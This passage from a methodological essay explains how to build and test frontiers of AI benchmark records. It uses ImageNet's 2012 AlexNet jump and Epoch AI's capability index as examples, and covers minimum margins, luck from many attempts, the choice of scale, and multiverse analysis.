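| 1998 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 2002 | 56 | 56 | 70 |
| 2003 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2006 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| March 2010 | 35 | 35 | 40 |
| 2011 | 31 | 31 | 40 |
| 2011 | 27 | 27 | 40 |
| February 2012 | 23 | 23 | 23 |

No result from 2006 to 2011 improves on 40 errors by the minimum margin, so the stricter frontier stays flat for nine years and then drops by 17 errors in February 2012. The actual progress came in four steps over two years. A minimum margin can make several small but real improvements look like one large one.

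The frontier should therefore include every improvement, with a column that marks those within the noise. Requiring a minimum margin is useful for supporting a claim about a single record, such as that a particular paper advanced the field, for counting how often records occur, and before treating one step as a break in the trend.

### How more attempts produce more records

If many teams try, one of them will probably get lucky. Suppose that methods never improve and that each attempt's score is a random draw from the same distribution. The tenth attempt is equally likely to have any rank among the first ten, so it has a one in ten chance of being the best so far. In general the nth attempt sets a record with probability 1/n, and the expected number of records after n attempts is

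1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

This comes to 2.9 records after 10 attempts, 5.2 after 100 and 7.5 after 1,000. Five records on a popular benchmark therefore don't prove that anybody found a better method.

The timing of the records is more informative. Erdil and Sevilla (2023) prove in an appendix to *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* that, under this model, the number of attempts needed to reach each new record grows by a factor of about 2.7 in the long run. If a field makes the same number of attempts every year, the waits between records should grow just as fast. But they found that the waits were constant or grew slowly in machine learning benchmarks and in speedrunning, the sport of finishing video games as quickly as possible.

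Steady records can still come from luck if the number of attempts grows exponentially. Erdil and Sevilla dislike this explanation because, with a free choice of distribution and number of attempts, it can fit any series of records. That is a good reason not to use it as a theory of progress, but luck is still a risk for a frontier around 2012 because the number of attempts did jump. ILSVRC had 24 teams in 2013, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, and 36 in 2014.

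A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose methods stood still from 2010 on, and each team's error was a random draw from a bell curve centred on 30 percent with a standard deviation of two points. The number of teams, counted across all of the competition's tasks, is real:

| Year | Teams | Total so far | Expected best error | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 11 | 26.8% | |
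| 2011 | 4 | 15 | 26.5% | 0.3 points |
| 2012 | 6 | 21 | 26.2% | 0.3 points |
| 2013 | 24 | 45 | 25.6% | 0.6 points |
| 2014 | 36 | 81 | 25.1% | 0.4 points |

Progress appears to double in 2013, the year after the supposed break, although no method has improved. The real falls were much larger than this effect, at 4.7 points in 2013 and 5.0 in 2014. Even if the standard deviation were five points, the extra teams would explain only 1.6 points of the fall in 2013. They can't explain AlexNet's result, because only six teams entered in 2012, about half as many as in 2010.

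Researchers don't publish their failed attempts, so on most benchmarks nobody knows how many there were. The best available substitute is the number of results published each year, including those that set no record. Anyone building a frontier can plot this number beneath it.

### Flat stretches and missed records

A flat stretch can mean that researchers tried and failed to beat the best result, or that nobody ran the test. The number of results from that period helps to tell which. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. More than 50 other models in the index came out during that year and none scored higher, so the flat stretch reflects a lack of better models rather than a lack of testing, at least for publicly released models.

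The flat line on Switchboard's 2000 test, by contrast, partly reflects missing tests, because evaluators scored IBM's better recogniser of 2004 on other calls.

Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead, scoring 126.51 against 126.19. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for its score runs from 122.14 to 128.87, so when the flat stretch ended is much less certain than it appears from the table. The next model on the frontier, in April 2024, scored only about a point higher.

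Carrying the best score forward is correct for a plot, but the carried values aren't new evidence. If a program turns the frontier into daily data, a record that stands for a year becomes 365 identical points. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four ways to prepare the data:

| Method | Data used |
|---|---|
| Records | one point for each model that beat all earlier ones |
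| Named releases | main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| Daily best | the best score so far, repeated every day |
| Daily interpolation | a straight line from each record to the next |

The last method is meant to avoid a bias in the others, which can make progress look faster when companies release models more often. The report's main conclusions were the same with all four. For 2012, however, interpolation would make AlexNet's jump, the event under study, look like 18 months of steady progress. On the 2010 ImageNet test, a straight line from 25.7 percent in June 2011 to 17.0 percent in December 2012 passes through about 21 percent in March 2012, when nobody is known to have had a system that good.

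A missed record also distorts the frontier. It never makes the next jump smaller, but it can move the excess in either direction. In the invented table, if the builder misses E, then G, which only tied with it, becomes the record. The fall in October 2012 is still 6.6 points, but the excess rises from 4.5 years to 6.0, because the same earlier progress now appears to have taken six months longer and the wait before the jump is shorter. If the builder misses G too, the fall grows to 7.0 points, but the excess drops to 2.3 years, because the earlier trend then rests on A to D, which improved quickly.

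### What the rules of existing datasets would do to 2012

Researchers usually build these datasets to answer other questions. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, wanted to know how much of the progress on ImageNet came from better algorithms and how much from more compute and data. They took at most the three best models from each paper. They excluded re-implementations of earlier models, as well as models designed by neural architecture search, in which a program looks for the best network design.

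The limit of three models per paper keeps a paper with twenty variants from dominating an average. A frontier doesn't need this limit, because only the best eligible result can be a record. If the limit is used anyway, the inclusion rules have to be applied first, or it can remove a record. Of the AlexNet paper's four error rates on the 2012 images, the best three all came from several networks or extra data. Someone who kept those three and then applied a rule requiring one network and supplied data would have nothing left from the paper, and the break would move to whichever result came next.

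Erdil and Besiroglu excluded re-implementations because they found the reported scores unreliable, and because an old model can benefit from newer software without anybody noticing. This rule is sensible for a frontier. A 2014 rerun of a 2010 method doesn't show what anybody had achieved in 2010, and dating it to 2010 would make the years before the break look better than they were. Reruns are still useful for linking two versions of a test, so they should stay in the dataset with a label.

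Models found by architecture search reached ImageNet years after AlexNet, so excluding them can't change the jump in 2012. It can only make later progress look slower, and so make a lasting change in slope harder to see. The exclusion made sense for Erdil and Besiroglu, who expected these models to respond differently to extra compute, but there is no reason to leave them out of a frontier of the best known results.

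Their dataset isn't suited to finding a break in 2012. They measure compute and training data relative to AlexNet's, count years from 2012, and assume that algorithms improved at a constant rate. They say their data are too sparse, and too concentrated in the later years, to show whether that rate changed.

Erdil and Sevilla took results from Papers with Code up to November 2021 and kept benchmarks with "eight or more records". This left 1,552 improvements on the frontier across 435 benchmarks, an average of 3.6 each. Only 254 benchmarks have three or more improvements, and the most any has is 13, so the eight records can't all be improvements. They probably counted results of any kind, which is a much weaker requirement.

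Requiring a minimum number of results favours benchmarks that were popular for a long time or during the years the website covered best. It tends to drop an older test that had three good results before 2010 and then fell out of use, even though such a test could show the earlier rate of progress. The benchmarks that remain average 3.6 improvements, so even an equal split around 2012 would leave fewer than two on each side. A study of the break should instead require a minimum number of records before 2012 and another minimum after it.

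Pooling hundreds of short series does show how uneven progress normally is. Erdil and Sevilla's model predicts the size of the next improvement on a logarithmic scale, and the top of its 95 percent range is about 54 times the bottom. AlexNet's step on the 2010 ImageNet test was about four times the previous one on that scale, which isn't exceptional. But the range is probably too wide, because records missing from Papers with Code make some steps look larger than they were.

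### Splitting the frontier by type of model

There is now a similar argument to the one about 2012 over Epoch AI's capability index, where the suspected cause is the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024.

In an analysis of 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025, Epoch AI built a single frontier from the running best score, which had 17 data points. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend, tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend, and kept the one with the smallest errors. That date was 8 April 2024, when progress sped up from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90 percent interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, which ends before the first reasoning model was released.

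In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) also found a bend in April 2024. The slope after the bend was 1.95 times the slope before it, just short of the factor of two they required before reporting an acceleration. When they tested their procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38 percent of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study.

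Splitting the frontier by model type appears to give a clearer answer, with reasoning models gaining 14 points a year and other models gaining 6. The split also explains the early bend. On 12 September 2024, Epoch AI's trend line is at 137.3 for reasoning models and about 132.6 for other models, so reasoning models began with a jump of nearly five points as well as a steeper slope. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024. A method that doesn't allow jumps would tend to put the bend between that crossing and September, even if nothing had changed before September.

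But the split can't show that reasoning caused the change. The analysis of all models tests whether and when the trend changed, while splitting them by type assumes that the second line starts at the release of the first reasoning model and gives each group its own slope. The split therefore attributes to reasoning the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* acknowledges that the division isn't clean, since companies also began to use more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more compute for each answer during the same months.

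The sorting rule further increases the overlap between model type and release date. With a few named exceptions, Epoch AI treats every model up to GPT-4.5, released on 27 February 2025, as non-reasoning, and every later model as reasoning. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, which answers without a separate reasoning stage. It scored 140.58, above GPT-4.5's 137.63, and would have extended the non-reasoning series, but the rule classifies it as reasoning. This doesn't affect the reasoning frontier, where better models already existed, but it prevents the slower, non-reasoning series from speeding up after February 2025.

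The slower line is also a poor guide to what would have happened without reasoning models. Once companies saw that reasoning worked, they had good reason to move their best researchers and most of their compute to it. Fewer and weaker attempts at non-reasoning models would slow their frontier even if the older approach could still improve.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* provides better evidence for the split than the two slopes do. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data and checked how well each predicted later scores. Separate lines for the two types did best across three of the four measures, although several other accelerating curves also did well. On the fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks, a single straight line did best. So the split is useful for forecasting, at least in mathematics and programming, but good forecasts don't show which of the simultaneous changes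 mattered.

Splitting image recognition systems into deep networks and older methods causes the same problems. The deep-learning line on ILSVRC starts in 2012 because AlexNet is its first point, and the older line soon runs out of strong entries because most teams switched to deep networks. Some systems don't fit either group. The University of Amsterdam's winning object detector in 2013 used hand-designed descriptions of colour and texture, then adjusted its scores with a convolutional network. Depending on how this system is classified, the older line either loses its best 2013 result or includes one that a neural network helped produce.

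A builder should therefore draw one frontier from all eligible systems and look for a break before adding any labels. Colouring the records by method afterwards shows whether the break came with deep networks or earlier, under the older methods. Drawing a separate line for each group of methods could hide the fact that the frontier had already started to fall faster before deep networks arrived.

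## A full calculation on ImageNet, 2010 to 2014

After drawing the frontier, a builder can measure how far a record is ahead of the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* makes this measurement for AlexNet, using the best top-5 errors from the first three ILSVRC competitions (28.2, 25.8 and 16.4 percent). It puts AlexNet three, four or six years ahead of the old trend, depending on the scale used for error. The calculation needs only these three numbers, so anyone can repeat it with other eligible scores to see how the result changes.

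### How AI Impacts counts excess years

AI Impacts illustrates excess years with a technology that had been improving by two units a year. It was at 600 units five years ago and is at 800 now. Gaining those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the excess is 95 years.

The past rate is the average rate between the first and last points of the earlier trend, not the slope of a fitted line. Because the method subtracts the waiting time, it measures how early a record came rather than how sudden it was. A field that made no progress for a century and then made a century's worth in one day would have no excess.

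AlexNet was one case in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which covers 38 trends, from bridge spans to chess programs. Its researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. They called a jump substantial if it equalled at least ten years of progress at the old rate, and large if it equalled at least a hundred. AlexNet's jump of three to six years was too small to count as substantial. Twenty of the trends had a substantial jump. The first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in energy released per weight of explosive.

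The ten-year threshold suits trends that run for decades or centuries, but ILSVRC was only two years old. On the plain error scale, at the old rate of 2.4 points a year, even a perfect system in 2012 would have been only 25.8 / 2.4 − 1 = 9.75 years ahead, so no result could have passed. On the other two scales, AlexNet would have needed an error below 9.7 or 13.3 percent. Its failure to reach ten years is therefore weak evidence about whether the jump was large for the field.

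### Why the scale matters

The three answers come from three ways of writing the same errors:

| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Old yearly gain | Gain in 2012 | Excess years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, in percent | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 / 2.4 − 1 = 2.9 |
| Natural logarithm of error | 3.339 | 3.250 | 2.797 | 0.089 | 0.453 | 0.453 / 0.089 − 1 = 4.1 |
| Reciprocal, as images per mistake | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 0.33 | 2.22 | 2.22 / 0.33 − 1 = 5.7 |

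Rounded to whole years, these are AI Impacts' figures. (It used logarithms to base 2, but the base cancels when one gain is divided by another.)

Steady progress means something different on each scale. On the raw scale, the error rate falls by the same number of percentage points every year. On the logarithmic scale, it falls by the same share of its previous value every year, here about 8.5 percent. On the reciprocal scale, the number of images a system labels per mistake grows by the same amount every year.

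AI Impacts prefers the last two because cutting error from 50 to 49 percent should be easier than cutting it from 2 to 1 percent, although both are one-point improvements. A straight line on the raw scale, falling 2.4 points a year, would also have reached zero error about eleven years after 2011 and then turned negative.

Extending the old trend by one year gives a similar error for 2012 on all three scales: 23.4 percent on the raw scale, 23.6 on the logarithmic one and 23.8 on the reciprocal one. The time needed to reach 16.4 percent on the old trend varies much more, at 3.9, 5.1 and 6.7 years from 2011, respectively. The logarithmic and reciprocal curves flatten as error falls, so each further percentage point takes longer and the same jump represents more years of progress.

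A curve of any of these shapes can pass through both earlier results, so they don't determine which scale is right. AI Impacts therefore calls the shape of the trend before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous". The choice of scale has to be based on something else, such as a longer-running benchmark or a general view about how error falls.

The choice of trend can greatly change the size of a jump, as the project's figures for ships show. Against a linear or exponential trend, the Royal Navy's largest warships made eleven jumps of ten years or more in tonnage and six in displacement. Against a hyperbolic trend, which is a straight line on the reciprocal scale, they made none. The steamship *Great Eastern* goes from about 400 years ahead of the trend to 11 or 13. The hyperbola shrinks the jumps for ships, which were growing ever faster, but makes AlexNet's jump look bigger because the error rate was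 heading towards zero.

### Other scores for 2012

AlexNet's team reported other results that year. A single network had an error of 18.2 percent, and the entry that used extra training data had 15.3 percent. Putting each into the same calculation, with the 2010 and 2011 errors unchanged, gives:

| Score used for 2012 | Raw error | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, 18.2% | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
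| Five networks, supplied data, 16.4% | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| Seven networks, extra data, 15.3% | 3.4 | 4.9 | 7.1 |

The smallest and largest answers differ by a factor of more than three, and both are correct arithmetic on AlexNet's published scores.

The 18.2 percent is a validation score and the other figures are test scores, but the difference hardly matters for these networks. A bigger problem is that the row excludes ensembles only for 2012, although the 2010 winner was an ensemble and the 2011 winner may have been one too.

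The row for 15.3 percent is valid only if nobody had used outside images to beat the two earlier winners. No better entry from those competitions is known, so the row is usable.

All nine answers share a weakness that no choice of score for 2012 can repair, which is that the old rate comes from two points. AI Impacts doesn't measure a jump with fewer than two earlier points, so AlexNet only just qualifies. Leaving out one team at a time shows how precarious this is:

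| Team left out | Best error in 2010 | Best error in 2011 | Best error in 2012 | Excess years, logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 25.8% | 16.4% | 4.1 |
| NEC group | 33.6% | 25.8% | 16.4% | 0.7 |
| Xerox | 28.2% | 31.0%, no record | 16.4% | too few earlier records |
| AlexNet's team | 28.2% | 25.8% | 26.2%, no record | no jump in 2012 |

The calculation depends on which groups entered, though their entries had no effect on how good AlexNet was. If the NEC group had not entered in 2010, the field would seem to have improved by 7.8 points the next year, and AlexNet would be less than a year ahead of schedule. Without Xerox's entry, there would have been no record in 2011, and the calculation would have been impossible.

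The steep fall in error after 2012 doesn't depend on any one team, unlike the slow progress before it, which depends on two. Russakovsky and colleagues list nine teams that had errors below 16.4 percent in 2013 using only the supplied images. Without that year's winner, Clarifai, the lowest error would have been 13.0 percent instead of 11.7. Without GoogLeNet, the lowest in 2014 would have been 7.3 percent instead of 6.7.

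### Adding 2013 and 2014

AI Impacts' study ends with AlexNet, so it can't show whether the faster progress lasted. The next two competitions used the same categories and test images as in 2012, which makes them the cleanest part of the series. The table uses the winners' errors on supplied data, to two decimals where the organisers give them:

| Year | Best error | Fall in points | Gain on log scale | Gain in images per mistake |
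|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 2012 | 16.42% | 9.4 | 0.45 | 2.21 |
| 2013 | 11.74% | 4.7 | 0.34 | 2.43 |
| 2014 | 6.66% | 5.1 | 0.57 | 6.50 |

On the logarithmic scale, the gain in 2012 is ln(25.8 / 16.42) = 0.45. The average yearly gain over the next two years is ln(16.42 / 6.66) / 2, which is also 0.45. The gain in 2011, the year before AlexNet, was only 0.09. The best system therefore made about 9 percent fewer mistakes in 2011 than the year before, while from 2012 to 2014 the number fell by an average of 36 percent a year. Because the 2012 gain matches the average for the next two years, this looks like a change in slope with no separate jump.

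The other two scales give different results. In percentage points, the fall of 9.4 in 2012 is almost twice the later yearly average of 4.9, so AlexNet looks like a jump followed by progress at about double the old rate. In images per mistake, the gain of 2.21 is only half the later yearly average of 4.46, so progress was still speeding up and 2012 doesn't stand out from the years after it. All three scales show faster progress after 2012 than before it, but whether AlexNet also brought a separate jump depends on the scale.

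The gains in 2013 and 2014 modestly favor the logarithmic scale, though two years are too few to settle the choice. Progress was steadier on that scale, where the 2014 gain was 1.7 times the 2013 gain, than on the reciprocal scale, where it was 2.7 times. Raw error was steadier still, at 1.1 times, but it can't keep falling by five points a year from 6.66 percent.

The match between 0.45 and 0.45 is also partly luck. Someone who stopped in 2013 would compare a gain of 0.45 with one of 0.34 and report a jump. Sampling error matters little, because the organisers' 99.9 percent interval for GoogLeNet, 6.40 to 6.92 percent, moves the later average by only about 0.02 either way. Year-to-year variation in progress matters more, and the two later gains differ by 0.23.

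Changing the score for 2012 moves progress between AlexNet's year and the two after it:

| Frontier | Error in 2012 | Error in 2014 | Gain in 2012 | Average yearly gain afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied data | 16.42% | 6.66% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Any training data | 15.32% | 6.66% | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| One network, ten views | 18.2% | 9.15% | 0.35 | 0.34 |

If extra data count, AlexNet's gain exceeds the later average by about 0.10, which amounts to a small jump of roughly a tenth fewer mistakes on top of the slope change. With one network and ten views per image in both years, the jump disappears again. If GoogLeNet's single network keeps all 144 of its views, its error is 7.89 percent and the later average rises to 0.42 a year, so AlexNet's own year looks slow by comparison. (Both single-network scores come from the validation images, and the gain in 2012 is still measured from Xerox's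 25.8 percent.)

Even with the frontier fixed, the conclusion that there was "no separate jump" depends on where the new trend starts. If it starts from the 2011 result, AlexNet is the trend's first year, but if it starts at AlexNet, the same numbers contain a level shift of 0.45 − 0.09 = 0.36 followed by a steeper slope. The competition ran once a year, so this test has no results between 2011 and AlexNet to distinguish the two interpretations.

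Excess years can't distinguish a single jump from a lasting acceleration either. Under AI Impacts' method, every new record raises the average rate used to judge the next one. On the logarithmic scale, the rate from 2010 to 2012 is 0.27 a year, which puts the 2013 winner only 0.2 years ahead of the trend. The rate then rises again, and the 2014 winner is 0.9 years ahead. A lasting fivefold acceleration therefore appears as one excess of about four years and two of less than a year. The method was built to find jumps, so measuring a change in slope requires comparing yearly gains directly.

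### Reporting every defensible version

A builder could publish any one of these results and defend it. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) proposed a way to handle this problem in psychology. They argue that raw observations rarely lead to a single dataset, because researchers have to exclude, combine and classify data, often with several reasonable options at each step. A multiverse analysis runs the same calculation on every dataset that reasonable choices could produce, in order to show how stable the result is and find the choices it depends on most.

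Steegen and colleagues use the example of two published studies of whether women's religious and political views change over the menstrual cycle. The first had found a statistically significant effect on religiosity, which differed between single women and women in relationships. Steegen and colleagues listed five choices, including which days count as fertile and whether a woman who is "dating or involved with only one partner" is single. These choices gave 180 combinations, of which 60 were internally inconsistent. Of the remaining 120, only seven produced a significant effect. In the second study, 88 of 210 did, and the results depended heavily on how the researchers classified relationships. A less ambiguous question about relationships would have removed that choice.

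Work on trends over time can be just as sensitive. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reran one such study in 3,072 versions, six of which matched all of the original findings. In about a third, at least one trend reversed.

The first step in building a frontier is to set the main rules in writing before plotting anything. For ILSVRC, these might be supplied data only, ensembles allowed, test scores where they exist, and the logarithm of error. Anyone who plots first will find it hard not to prefer the rules that give the cleaner break. But as Steegen and colleagues point out about preregistration, setting the rules in advance only stops the data from influencing the choice. It still yields one result out of many, and readers can't see how the others would have looked.

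The next step is to list the alternatives and run them all. For the excess in 2012, the scores and scales above give nine versions. A further choice concerns the difficulty of the test. An AlexNet-type network found the 2012 images about 1.2 points harder than the 2010 ones, and that change could have come in 2011 or in 2012. Putting the earlier winners on the 2012 level of difficulty adds 18 versions:

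| Assumption | Score for 2012 | Raw error | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test got harder in 2011 | 18.2% | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| | 16.4% | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| | 15.3% | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Test got harder in 2012 | 18.2% | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| | 16.4% | 3.4 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| | 15.3% | 3.9 | 5.7 | 8.4 |

The 27 answers run from 1.1 to 8.4 years, with a median of 3.6. To find which choice matters most, the builder varies one at a time while holding the other two fixed, and averages the differences. Changing the scale from raw error to the reciprocal moves the answer by 2.7 years on average. Changing the assumption about the test moves it by 2.4, and changing the score for 2012 moves it by 1.9. The builder could then summarize the result by reporting that AlexNet was 4.1 years ahead of the earlier trend under the main rules, that the full range was 1.1 to 8.4, and that the choice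 of scale affected the result most.

Some combinations of choices should be left out of the set. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis, recommends checking whole combinations as well as individual options, since two reasonable choices can be unreasonable together. It also recommends documenting what is left out and why. On the fixed 2010 test, using single models throughout, whole-year dates and the reciprocal scale puts AlexNet 11.3 years ahead, past the ten-year threshold. But exact dates are available for all three results, and using them lowers the figure to 8.3. The builder should exclude the whole-year version and say so, because a reader who calculates it independently may otherwise suspect that someone hid it.

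Short and colleagues also distinguish between versions that are defensible and versions that are interchangeable, which bears on the 15.3 percent figure. Two versions can each be defensible but measure different things, as the supplied-data and any-data frontiers do. Reporting them separately is cleaner, because pooling them makes the range look like uncertainty about one quantity when part of it is a difference between two. Using only the supplied-data ensemble leaves nine versions, which range from 1.6 to 6.9 years.

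The share of versions on one side of a line is not a probability. The 27 answers reuse the same few scores, and a builder could add near-copies of a favourite version until it dominated the count. Steegen and colleagues admit that the list of options is subjective, and they set no threshold for calling a result robust. The exercise shows which assumptions a reader has to accept to get a given answer.

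It also covers only the choices on the list. Removing one team in 2010 reduced AlexNet's excess the most, from 4.1 years to 0.7, and no inclusion rule would remove that team. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a current measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the estimates for recent models by up to 35 percent. But the mix of tasks in the test can often change them by a factor of two in either direction, so METR names the task mix as the main uncertainty, ahead of any choice in the analysis.

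The same page reports that leaving out the publicly available tasks changes most models' results by 5 to 10 percent, but cuts the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model, from about 12 hours to just over seven. The top result sets the frontier, so the builder should always report how each choice changes that result, not just the average effect.

### Signs of a fragile frontier

Readers of a finished plot can check much of this without the dataset, most quickly by counting the records before the break. A long flat line may contain only one result, and two records, as on ILSVRC, give an unreliable estimate of the rate. A careful source will acknowledge a weak baseline. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), for example, reports a clear acceleration in solutions to mathematical problems but cautions that a reliable historical baseline is hard to construct.

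The records after the break are worth counting too. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight segments to OpenAI's published scores for its models on text from the company's own code, leaving out one internal model. The logarithm of perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The models were all tested on the same held-out text, which removes one common source of false breaks. But the steep segment covers less than ten months, so its slope is much less certain than the earlier one.

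It also matters whose results make up the frontier on each side. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, splits Epoch AI's capability index by company. The frontier's slope roughly doubled in 2024, but on this reading only OpenAI's models sped up then, and they happened to be the frontier. Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. A plot of only the best model can't show whether the whole field accelerated or one company pulled ahead. On ILSVRC, the later entries help distinguish the two, because nine teams had passed AlexNet's score within a year.

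A reader can also check a break by eye by leaving out a point. If the break vanishes or doubles when one early record is covered, the claim depends on that record. Epoch AI did this systematically in its study of recent acceleration, removing one observation at a time or a tenth of the data in a block. It kept every curve that beat the overall best curve in at least 5 percent of these trials, which gave a group of plausible curves instead of a single one.

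The vertical axis can also reveal problems with a frontier. If a jump appears in percentage points but disappears on a logarithmic scale, as AlexNet's does once 2013 and 2014 are included, the choice of scale needs justification. A slope change that depends on the last year plotted also needs justification. A reader can check a jump by hand by dividing each error rate by the previous one.

Finally, the source should state how many models and what training data produced the last record before the break and the first one after it. The plot doesn't show whether the same rules applied to both, and without that information the size of the break is unknown, however precisely someone has calculated it.
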